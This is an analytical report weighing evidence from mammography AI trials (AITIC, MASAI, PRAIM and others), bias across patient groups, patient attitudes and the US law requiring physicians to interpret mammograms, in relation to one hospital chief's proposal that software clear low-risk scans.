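The two methods together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI method alone found 54, and the standard method alone found 24. The software had cleared 11 of those 24. It had flagged the other 13, but the two radiologists who read them with AI support did not recall the women.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by the company that makes Transpara, compares the 11 cancers with the 54. But the 54 are all the cancers that the standard method missed and the AI method found, so the like-for-like comparison is with the full 24. That comparison still favours AI by more than two to one.

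But the 54 gains and the 11 losses have different causes. The 11 losses came from clearing low-scoring scans without a radiologist reading them. The 54 gains came from radiologists reading flagged scans with the software's help, and perhaps partly from luck, since any two new readers will find a few cancers that two others missed. A clinic could give its radiologists the same help and still have them read the low-scoring scans. It would presumably keep most of the 54 and find some of the 11 too, but it would lose the reduction in workload. The researchers did not test that arrangement. AITIC therefore supports clearing combined with assistance over unaided reading, but it can't show the net effect of clearing alone.

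According to ScreenPoint Medical, 91 percent of the 11 missed cancers had been caught by only one of the two standard readers, which would be 10 of the 11. If so, one radiologist reading alone would have caught about 6, half of those 10 plus the one that both readers saw. According to OncoDaily, most of the 11 were subtle. But in an older test with a different threshold, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, clearing the lower-scoring half of the scans would have missed 7 cancers, a tenth of the total, and a panel of radiologists judged 6 of those 7 to be clearly visible.

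Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on 3D scans. The software cleared about 9,150 of those scans and 10,770 flat ones, so it missed 10 cancers per 10,000 cleared 3D scans and 2 per 10,000 cleared flat scans. If the true rates were equal, nine or more of the 11 would be on 3D scans less than 2 percent of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but with such small numbers its size is very uncertain. Elías-Cabot and colleagues asked for more research on how the software performs on 3D mammograms.

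Archive studies of the same software version had suggested a lower miss rate than the 5.6 percent (11 of 198 cancers) in Córdoba. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, a Norwegian study of 99,489 women, clearing scans with scores of 1 to 7 would have removed 70.8 percent of the scans and missed 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening, or 3.1 percent. In another Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, 26 of 949 such cancers, or 2.7 percent, had scores in that range. Córdoba's use of 3D scans may explain some of the gap.

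These counts leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Some of those will appear later as interval cancers, but the paired design can't attribute them to either method, because every woman had both. When only the standard readers caught a cancer, doctors diagnosed it, so nobody can now observe whether it would otherwise have become a lump within months or gone undetected until the next mammogram. The researchers could still count the cancers that appear over the following two years in women whose scans the software cleared. That would give a full error rate for the software's normal results, like the one Hovda and colleagues calculated in Norway.

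### Suhail's prediction of immediate harm

AITIC allows a rough test of Suhail's warning to Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and death. Letting AI clear scans alone would have missed 11 cancers that two radiologists found among 31,301 women, or one for about every 2,800 women. Compared with one unaided radiologist, on the estimate above, it would miss one more for about every 5,000 women. A large hospital system would soon screen that many, so Suhail is right that some women would soon get a false normal result that a doctor would have prevented.

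His case is much weaker if he meant that patients as a group would do worse. Under the AI method, 24 women would have lost a diagnosis at screening and 54 would have gained one. Those numbers aren't quite comparable, because the AI method's extra finds were disproportionately early disease. It found 35 percent more carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, but only 10.1 percent more invasive cancers. Even so, the AI method as a whole looks unlikely to cause a net loss on flat mammograms. On 3D mammograms, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

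AITIC provides almost no evidence about deaths. According to OncoDaily, the researchers reported no adverse events, but two radiologists had also read every cleared scan, so the trial did not expose anyone to the risk Suhail described. A death from a late diagnosis would usually come years afterwards, so his "immediately" is hard to defend, but the possibility of later deaths remains untested.

Katz can't claim the result as support either, because two radiologists with AI support read each flagged scan in Córdoba, and his scheme would use one. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, shows that the original plan allowed single as well as double reading of scans that score above 7, but the published comparison used double reading. A single reader would probably find fewer of the 54 extra cancers,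 and the 11 on cleared scans would still be missed.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues think letting AI clear scans could be safe and effective, but they want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software's performance in place before radiologists stop looking at a large share of scans. Radiologists already do some of this while reading scans, since they notice when an image is blurred or a breast is badly positioned.

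### MASAI: one reader instead of two

Unlike the AITIC researchers, the MASAI researchers could measure the number of interval cancers under each method. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Random assignment of so many women makes the two groups nearly identical in age, health and risk, so any sizeable difference afterwards comes from the way radiologists read the scans. Each woman received the result of only one method, and the researchers followed her for two years.

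The software again scored scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that the number of readings fell 44 percent, from 109,692 to 61,248.

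There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had agreed to call the AI method noninferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they narrowly did. Headlines about a 12 percent cut overstate the result, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 18 percent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the fall was not statistically significant, but the panel still sees the trial as confirming a role for AI-supported reading.

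The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. If the two methods were equally sensitive, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not in situ cancers.

Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, and only slightly because fewer interval cancers appeared. The detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 imply roughly 75 more cancers found in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. So most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. All of them raise the measured sensitivity, although many would have been found at the next mammogram, perhaps at a larger size, and a few might never have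 caused harm.

There is some evidence that the AI method caught the cancers that are most important to find. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres or had grown into nearby tissue (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues did not formally test these differences, so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

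Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) includes a favourable assessment of the MASAI trial by Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona. He treats the 12 percent fall in interval cancers as a real improvement, which is too generous. More usefully, he notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and that it recorded nothing about race or ethnicity. He also stresses that the software was not a substitute for the radiologist. The trial's lead author has said that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals.

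The trial shows that, with AI support, a second reader adds little on most scans. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, it can't show that the first reader adds little as well. It would help to know how many cancers single readers found among scans with scores of 1 to 7, the range that AITIC cleared. If they found hardly any, the case for clearing those scans would be considerably stronger.

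Kristina Lång, who led the study, said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions had begun to introduce the method before the final results were available. Under this method, a human still reads each scan.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM is by far the largest of the three and the hardest to interpret. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and the analysis included 461,818 of them. It used an earlier version of Vara's software, which tagged the least suspicious scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans normal, a "safety net" alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

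For each scan, each of the two radiologists decided whether to use the viewing program with AI. Eisemann and colleagues put the scan in the AI group if at least one of them used it. This produced 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group, but the assignment was not random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they opened a scan, and some read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the old software could enlarge all four images at once and its notes were easier to share with colleagues at the meeting where they settled doubtful cases. As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4 percent of scans in the AI group as normal, against 53.3 percent in the control group, and the control group had a larger share of suspicious scans.

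The researchers learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each scan was to be read in the AI viewer, given the radiologist and whether the software had tagged the scan as normal. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and little weight to those from radiologists who nearly always or nearly never used it. After this weighting, the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and tags.

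| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) |

The detection result looks fairly solid, since AI was ahead both before and after the adjustment. The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, which turned a large increase into a small decrease. The habit of saving easy scans for the AI viewer can't explain that reversal, because it should have lowered recall in the AI group, and correcting for it would raise the figure. The change must come mainly from differences among the radiologists, and presumably those who used AI most recalled more women anyway. The adjustment may well be right, but readers have to trust it, whereas MASAI's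 results don't require such an adjustment.

Eisemann and colleagues checked their method by running it on a placebo comparison, where there was no true effect to find. The estimated difference was 0.8 percent, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, which easily allows for a remaining bias of several percentage points. Another reason for care is that Vara has an interest in the outcome, and Stefan Bunk, the second author, is one of its founders.

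The most informative part of PRAIM for Katz's scheme is the 262,055 scans (56.7 percent of the total) that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists read them all and found 45 cancers, or 1.7 per 10,000. That is lower than Lubarsky's 3 per 10,000, but it counts only cancers that radiologists found at the time.

Of the 45 cancers, radiologists found 25 among the tagged scans in the control group, where neither radiologist reported in the AI viewer, and 20 among those in the AI group. The rates were 2.3 and 1.3 per 10,000. Perhaps radiologists who saw the word "normal" looked less carefully, which would fit the Nottingham results. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans that the software had left unclassified. But the radiologists chose which scans to read in which viewer, and the numbers are small, so the difference in detection rates could have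 another cause.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans, by removing every recall and every cancer that radiologists had found among those scans in the AI group. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, recall would have been 15.0 percent lower, and the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 percent. This resembles AITIC's result without the recall problem, but it comes from a calculation, not from practice, and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before.

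Detection hardly changed because the extra cancers in PRAIM came largely from the safety net, which led radiologists to reverse "normal" verdicts and find 204 cancers. The loss of 20 cancers from the tagged scans was small by comparison. As in Córdoba, the software's benefit came from helping radiologists notice cancers, and a hospital could have that benefit while radiologists still read every scan.

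PRAIM has no results yet on interval cancers. It found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis is a more serious worry than in MASAI. Vara cites PRAIM as the foundation for its European certificate to clear mammograms alone, but as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, the study tested assisted double reading.

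Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, suspect that studies like PRAIM exaggerate the benefit. When they pooled five studies without random assignment, detection was 22 percent higher with AI. In three randomised or paired trials, it was 13 percent higher, with a confidence interval that included no effect. They argue that biased comparisons would produce this pattern. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because MASAI, the one large randomised trial in this group, found a larger gain (29 percent) than PRAIM.

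They also conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. Their search ended in December 2025, three months before AITIC appeared, so it did not include the trial that bears most directly on clearing.

### Other trials, and one that has just begun

Most other prospective studies test AI in place of the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a paired Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women. Its senior author, Fredrik Strand, went further than the MASAI researchers and told AuntMinnie that AI can both assist with and replace radiologists' readings (*Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*). In his study, AI replaced the readings of one of the two radiologists.

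*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after a Danish screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as new staff or machines. Still, the fall in false positives suggests that using AI does not inevitably lead to extra recalls like those in Córdoba.

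Two British studies of Google's mammography software, both from March 2026, show problems that would matter for using AI to clear scans. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI on archived scans from 45,602 women. Where a case needed arbitration, a pair of readers drawn from a group of 22 made the final decision. The result was noninferior to two human readers on both sensitivity and specificity. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4 percent of the cancers that later became interval cancers. After arbitration, that figure fell to 8.8 percent because the human readers rejected most of the AI's early detections.

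The readers often had reason to dismiss the software's flags. In 36 of the 84 cancers that it flagged and they dismissed, the software had not marked the right place. But any scheme that accepts some missed cancers among cleared scans in exchange for finding more among flagged ones depends on radiologists trusting the software when they see nothing themselves, and in this study they usually did not. Although the number of readings halved, arbitrations rose by 53 percent, and total reading time fell by only about 40 percent.

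In the other study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested the software on 115,973 archived mammograms, then ran it at 12 clinics on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect patients' care. The clinic data differed enough from the archive that they had to reset the threshold. A threshold that has drifted matters more when software clears scans by itself than when a radiologist reads every scan, because it changes the number of missed cancers with no radiologist checking those scans.

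Another recent trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to add examinations for women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported that among the women AI rated as high risk, those who had an additional MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. Katz spoke of AI as a way to do less reading, but in this trial the same kind of score led to more imaging for some women.

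The largest trial so far, EDITH, began in England on 23 November 2026. It will cost £10 million and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes EDITH as a test of AI in place of the second reader. If so, a human will still read every woman's scan.

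## Whether the European results apply to American hospitals

An American hospital that copied the method of the Swedish MASAI trial would have more reading to do. MASAI cut the number of readings by 44 percent by having one radiologist instead of two read most scans. American clinics already use only one, so they would have to add a second reading for the remaining scans. In the Spanish AITIC trial, the software removed scans from the radiologists' list, which saves work however many radiologists would have read them.

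### One reader instead of two

The table applies the two trials' proportions to 10,000 women.

| Arrangement | Readings | Compared with double reading | Compared with single reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every scan | 20,000 | | +100% |
| One radiologist reads every scan | 10,000 | −50% | |
| MASAI: one reads most scans, two read the highest-scoring | 11,600 | −42% | +16% |
| AITIC: AI clears 64%, two read the rest | 7,300 | −64% | −27% |
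| Katz: AI clears 64%, one reads the rest | 3,600 | −82% | −64% |

(MASAI's own figure is 44 percent because its control group averaged slightly more than two readings per woman.)

Katz's arrangement saves the most readings, but only one radiologist reads each flagged scan, instead of two as in Córdoba, so an American hospital might not match AITIC's detection rate. The hospital could add a second reader for flagged scans, which is the arrangement AITIC tested, and still do 27 percent fewer readings than today.

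Clearing has an easier standard to meet in the United States, however, because it has to do as well as one radiologist there, rather than two as in Europe. One radiologist alone would probably have caught only about 6 of the 11 cancers that AITIC's software cleared, so by the American standard the software would have missed about 6 extra cancers rather than 11.

### 3D scans, recalls, intervals and ages

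AITIC's headline result is less relevant to American hospitals because they widely use 3D mammography, while nearly all of the rise in detection came from flat mammograms and most of the wrongly cleared cancers were on 3D scans. Archive studies of 3D scans are more encouraging. In the Norwegian test that Chae describes, clearing about 70 percent of the scans would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. *Artificial Intelligence for Reducing Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2022) describes a simulation with 3D scans from two health care networks. The software cleared 39.6 percent of the 5,182 test examinations, sensitivity fell from 90.8 to 90.0 percent, and recalls fell by a quarter, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Says AI Could Reduce Breast Cancer Screening Workload*. Each 3D scan the software clears also saves more time, since 3D scans can take up to twice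 as long to read as flat ones.

The case for letting software clear scans is stronger in America, because recall rates are higher and there are more unnecessary recalls to prevent. *Outcomes by Race in Breast Cancer Screening With Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports recall rates of 7.3 percent for 3D mammograms and 8.1 percent for 2D ones across about 654,000 American screening examinations. MASAI's rates were about 2 percent. The gap is partly because many European programmes settle doubtful cases by discussion. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* credits this practice with keeping recalls low in Norway. A radiologist reading alone has no such check on her false alarms, but software that cleared some of those scans first would provide one.

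Most European programmes invite women for screening every two years, while many American women go every year. If the software clears a scan with a visible tumour, a woman who returns after one year has an earlier chance of having it found. This helps only if she returns, and the software could give the same slow-growing tumour a low score again.

American screening usually starts at 40, whereas AITIC enrolled women from 50. Women in their forties have fewer cancers, denser breasts and more recalls than older women (10.5 percent at ages 40 to 44 on 3D scans, against 6.1 percent at 60 to 69). A hospital would therefore benefit greatly from having software clear their scans, but the software may perform worse in this age group. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that all three AI systems it tested did better in women over 70 than in women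 aged 40 to 49.

That study also tested thresholds set on one age group and applied to all ages. A threshold set on women in their forties raised false positives by 130 to 232 percent, depending on the product, while one set on women aged 70 to 74 lowered both false positives and detection. A threshold from a programme for women over 50 would probably clear too many scans from an American hospital's younger patients.

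### American simulations of clearing

American researchers have mostly studied clearing on archived scans, removing those with low scores and counting what radiologists had originally found in them. The San Francisco simulation by Bernstein and colleagues is useful because only one radiologist originally read each scan. Its counts show how many cancers clearing would have missed and how many healthy women would have avoided a recall.

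| Scans cleared by Mirai | Cancers lost that radiologists had found | Unnecessary recalls avoided | Recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 593 | about 300 |
| 21% | 11 | 1,345 | 122 |
| 36% | 30 | 2,444 | 81 |
| 56% | 75 | 4,109 | 55 |
| 75% | 141 | 5,803 | 41 |

These figures assume that radiologists read the remaining scans exactly as before. Clearing three quarters of the scans would have prevented 63 percent of unnecessary recalls, a large benefit that a count of missed cancers leaves out. But the trade-off between missed cancers and avoided recalls worsens as the software clears more scans, because the additional scans are more suspicious.

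Whether the exchange is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggest a way to make that judgement explicit. They assign a value to each outcome and calculate whether having AI clear scans raises the total. Their analysis uses a relative utility of 162, which roughly means that finding one cancer counts as much as avoiding 162 unnecessary recalls.

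By that standard, Mirai passes when it clears a tenth of the San Francisco scans and fails when it clears a fifth. The margin is thin, since the result depends on 2 cancers in the first case and 11 in the second. The calculation also assigns no value to the radiologists' time or to any extra cancers they might find among the flagged scans. Bernstein and colleagues fairly object that such utilities are hard to define and harder to justify, but any threshold implies some such rate of exchange.

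*A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* reports much better results with a network built to clear scans. Developers at Whiterabbit.ai, which also funded the work, set the network's threshold to catch 99 percent of cancers and tested it on two-dimensional mammograms from two American institutions. At the first, the software cleared 41.6 percent of the scans and none of the 95 cancers that radiologists had found, and unnecessary recalls fell by 31.1 percent. At the second, it cleared 19.5 percent of the scans and none of the 322 cancers that radiologists had found, and unnecessary recalls fell by 11.9 percent.

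The software missed none of the 95 cancers, but a true miss rate of up to about 3 percent could plausibly produce the same result. The difference in workload between the two institutions is harder to dismiss. The developers had used other scans from the first institution to train the network and choose the threshold, while the second institution's scans were entirely new to it. A hospital buying the software would be in the same position as the second institution, so it should plan for a reduction in workload closer to a fifth than to two fifths until it has tested the product on its own scans.

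### Patients like those of a public hospital

New York's public hospitals treat many women whom these archives represent poorly. The largest relevant American test comes from Emory University's hospitals, and nearly half of its examinations were of Black women. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit's 3D software on 163,449 screening examinations from 2013 to 2020. Lunit partly funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

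At Emory, Lunit's software at its standard threshold flagged 73 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found and 7 percent of the scans from women without cancer. In the test that Lunit submitted to the FDA, the figures were 86 and 16 percent. The AUC was nearly the same in both (0.91 and 0.93), so the software ranked scans about equally well, but at the same threshold it flagged a smaller share of scans at Emory, both with and without cancer. Lunit chose that threshold for assisting radiologists. If Emory had used it to clear scans, the software would have cleared about 92 percent of them and missed 366 cancers that radiologists had caught. It did flag 33 of the 105 cancers that radiologists had missed. A lower threshold would clear fewer cancers, but the published results cover only the standard one.

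The table gives sensitivity for the main groups, counting only cancers that radiologists had found.

| Group | Cancers | Flagged by the software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 653 | 71% | 67–74 |
| White women | 619 | 77% | 73–80 |
| Asian women | 61 | 69% | 57–81 |
| Hispanic women | 27 | 70% | 52–87 |
| Under 50 | 182 | 71% | 64–77 |
| 50 to 75 | 998 | 72% | 69–75 |
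| 75 and over | 188 | 81% | 76–87 |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% | 49–76 |
| Invasive cancer | 914 | 83% | 80–85 |
| Non-invasive cancer | 454 | 55% | 50–60 |

The software's AUC was 0.91 for Black women and 0.92 for White women, and Brown-Mulry and colleagues call its performance robust across race, ethnicity and age. But clearing depends on a threshold, and at this one the software missed 29 percent of the cancers in Black women and 23 percent of those in White women. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The gap could still be a fluke, because the researchers compared many groups, or the two groups could have had different kinds of cancer. Still, six percentage points would mean about 39 more missed cancers among the 653, and only 4 percent of the patients in Lunit's training data were Black, so a hospital with many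 Black patients should check for the gap before clearing anything.

The study included only 27 cancers among Hispanic women, so its data are consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90% for this group. That uncertainty is a serious gap in the evidence for a hospital system in New York.

The software's performance varied more clearly with breast density and cancer type than with race. It missed nearly half of the non-invasive cancers and a third of the cancers on scans with calcium specks, which 3D images may show less well. The Emory radiologists had both flat and 3D images, while the software received only the 3D ones, so the lack of flat images may explain some of its misses. Missing a non-invasive cancer is also less harmful, on average, than missing an invasive one.

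An average can hide poor results in a smaller group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a test of another model on Emory's archive. The model's sensitivity was only 62 percent for Black women with the least dense breasts, though its sensitivity for Black women overall showed no such weakness. Its flags were also correct less often for Black women than for other groups.

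Software may also raise more false alarms for women who aren't White. Based on the counts in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the software gave a high score to about 10 percent of non-White women and 6 percent of White women who had biopsy clips but not cancer. Among women who had had breast surgery, the figures were about 9 and 6 percent. These figures aren't adjusted for age. Under Katz's scheme, a false alarm leads first to a radiologist's reading, which every woman gets now, so the immediate effect is a smaller saving. The false alarm would harm the woman if it made the radiologist more likely to recall her.

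First mammograms are a separate difficulty because the radiologist has no earlier scan to compare them with. This may favour software, since Lunit's product does not use earlier scans and the Norwegian model did about as well without them. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* offers the most direct evidence, from 89,855 Korean women at their first screening. The radiologists caught 69.9 percent of the cancers, and the sensitivity of Lunit's software working alone was not significantly different. But the women's average age was 43.5, and only 143 of them had cancer. A woman who first comes to a public hospital at 60 may have a tumour that has been growing for years. Older women having a first mammogram have more cancers to find, so the same sensitivity would leave more cancers among the cleared scans. Whiterabbit.ai's network uses earlier images and reports where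 they exist, so its good results may not hold for women having their first mammogram.

The archives also leave out women without follow-up records. Bernstein and colleagues included only examinations with at least a year of follow-up imaging in the same health system. Brown-Mulry and colleagues excluded about 39,000 of roughly 203,000 examinations, some because the women had left Emory's care and nobody could tell whether they had cancer. Women who lose their insurance, move or miss appointments are probably more common in a public system. A false normal result is also most dangerous for them, because they may not come back a year later.

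### What women say about AI reading alone

*Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 518 women who came for screening at a Dallas hospital in 2023. Only 4.4 percent were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone, while 71 percent wanted it as a second reader. About a fifth wanted an immediate result from AI, while 57 percent were willing to wait between several hours and a few days for a radiologist's reading.

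Some 58 percent of them expected AI to detect breast cancer at least as well as a radiologist, so doubts about the software explain little of their reluctance. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,534 patients at a clinic for women with breast symptoms, 66.1 percent still preferred a radiologist to review the scan even if AI proved more accurate. *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises an Italian survey of 800 women in which 94 percent said radiologists should always give their own reading. Better trial results alone may therefore not overcome women's reluctance.

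The Dallas survey may even overstate how willing public hospital patients would be to accept AI. Two thirds of the respondents had at least a college degree, and 43 percent had an annual income above $100,000. Women with more than a college degree had about twice the odds of agreeing to some use of AI, while Black women had about 0.4 times the odds of White women. Black and Hispanic women also worried more about bias, and they had reason to, because Lunit's training data included few Black women. Only 15 percent of the clinic's patients answered the survey, so the exact percentages should be given little weight, but the survey shows no sign of majority support for AI reading alone.

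Asking for consent could therefore eliminate most of the savings. Three quarters of the Dallas women thought a hospital should ask before using AI. Suppose a hospital let software clear scans only for the 4.4 percent of women who were comfortable with that, and the software cleared 64 percent of their scans. The hospital would save about 3 percent of its readings. Acceptance would probably grow with familiarity, since women who said they knew more about AI were also more willing to have it used. But these women were answering a questionnaire, and women might decide differently if they had a real choice between AI now and a radiologist next week.

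### The American trial and the cost of waiting

The main American trial under way is PRISM, which UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* calls the country's first large randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It uses Transpara, the software used in AITIC, on 3D mammograms. A computer randomly switches the AI on or off for each scan before a radiologist opens it, according to UC San Diego's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance*. The target is 400,000 examinations at six health systems. One is Boston Medical Center, a safety-net hospital, so PRISM should include some of the patients missing from other studies.

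Recruitment began in October 2025. The registry entry, *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, gives March 2028 as the completion date for the main results and March 2030 for the whole study. Joann Elmore, one of its leaders, wants to know "whether AI helps or hinders — and for whom", and the National Cancer Institute lists planned subgroup analyses. Those analyses may be limited by the small number of missed cancers. At ordinary American rates, with about 200,000 examinations in each group, radiologists would find roughly 1,000 cancers and miss about 160 within a year. Chance variation could easily hide a 12 percent difference in missed cancers, like MASAI's, even before the women are divided by race.

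PRISM also won't test clearing, because a radiologist reads every scan in both groups. But if the researchers publish how many cancers radiologists found at each software score, a hospital could estimate how many cancers it would miss by clearing American 3D scans at a given threshold.

Hannah Milch, another of the trial's leaders, defends the wait by pointing to computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots, according to UCLA Health. American clinics adopted it rapidly in the early 2000s, and she treats it as a warning that promising results do not always carry over into practice. Her argument is especially strong for clearing, where a radiologist can't correct the software's misses.

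Blackstone (2026) argues in *AI Reads First* that present practice does harm too. She criticises radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork and leave the reading to them, because it is in the reading that cancers are missed. She is right that delay does harm, but her main evidence is the MASAI trial, which supports giving radiologists AI assistance soon, not letting software clear scans on its own.

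Waiting to let AI clear mammograms without a radiologist would mainly use up radiologists' time. American clinics perform more than 38 million mammograms a year, so clearing between 19.5 and 41.6 percent of them, as in Whiterabbit.ai's two American tests, would save about 7 to 16 million readings annually. Waiting would lead to more deaths only if hospitals would have used the saved time to screen women who now go without, or to find cancers sooner.

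A hospital could repeat AITIC's paired design on its own patients instead of waiting for PRISM or letting the software clear scans now. A radiologist would still read every scan, which would presumably satisfy federal law. Radiologists would have more work at first because they would read the flagged scans twice, but the hospital would learn which cancers the software misses in its patients before any woman depends on it. Katz's system would be a particularly good place to do this because it treats the women for whom the existing studies provide the least evidence.

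## The American laws that require a physician to read

Katz asked the other hospital chiefs about changing New York State's regulations, but changing them would not be enough to let his hospitals clear mammograms without a physician. The main obstacle is the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, which requires a physician to interpret mammograms, and no state can relax that requirement. The FDA enforces the Act but probably has no power to make an exception for software, so Katz would need Congress to amend it. Even then, the FDA would have to authorise software to clear mammograms, and New York might have to change its own law too.

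| Rule | What it requires | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography Quality Standards Act | A physician interprets the mammogram and signs the report | Congress |
| FDA's mammography regulations | The report names that physician, who must have set qualifications | The FDA, within the limits of the Act |
| FDA authorisation of devices | Software used on mammograms has authorisation for that use | The FDA, when a developer applies |
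| New York's licensing law | Only licensed people practise medicine, which includes diagnosis | The state legislature |
| New York's hospital code | Hospitals run their radiology services to state standards | State health officials |

### What the Act requires

The Act applies to every American facility that takes or reads mammograms, except those of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Each facility needs a certificate, and to keep it must meet quality standards that the FDA writes. The U.S. Code's *Title 42*, which contains the text of the Act, requires these standards to include "a requirement that mammograms be interpreted by a physician" and a requirement for a written report of the results, signed by the interpreting physician.

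The FDA's regulations, published in *Title 21* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, require every mammogram report to name the physician who interpreted the scan. They limit the term "interpreting physician" to licensed physicians who meet the FDA's qualifications. Under Katz's scheme, nobody could truthfully sign the report on a cleared scan. Sending the scans to an outside company would not help, because the facility that takes the mammogram stays responsible for the standards when the interpretation happens elsewhere.

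States may add to these standards, but their laws must be "at least as stringent" as the Act. A state can also take over certifying its facilities from the FDA, but it must then apply the federal standards. New York could therefore require two physicians to read every mammogram, but it could not remove the requirement that a physician read them.

The Act requires a physician to read the scans, but the physician need not be a radiologist. A doctor can qualify with a state licence, three months of formal training in mammography, 60 hours of education in the subject and 240 supervised readings within six months. In principle, a hospital could train some of its other doctors to read the low-scoring scans with the software's help, though they might not read them well.

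The Act also sets no minimum time for looking at a scan. An American radiologist could lawfully read as fast as the radiologists in PRAIM, who typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, provided she actually looked at the images. A physician who signed a batch of reports without opening the images would hardly have interpreted them, though the Act does not define "interpret." A hospital could therefore save some of the time Katz wants to save without any change in the law. It would save less time than if it let the software clear scans alone, but its radiologists would still catch some of the software's misses.

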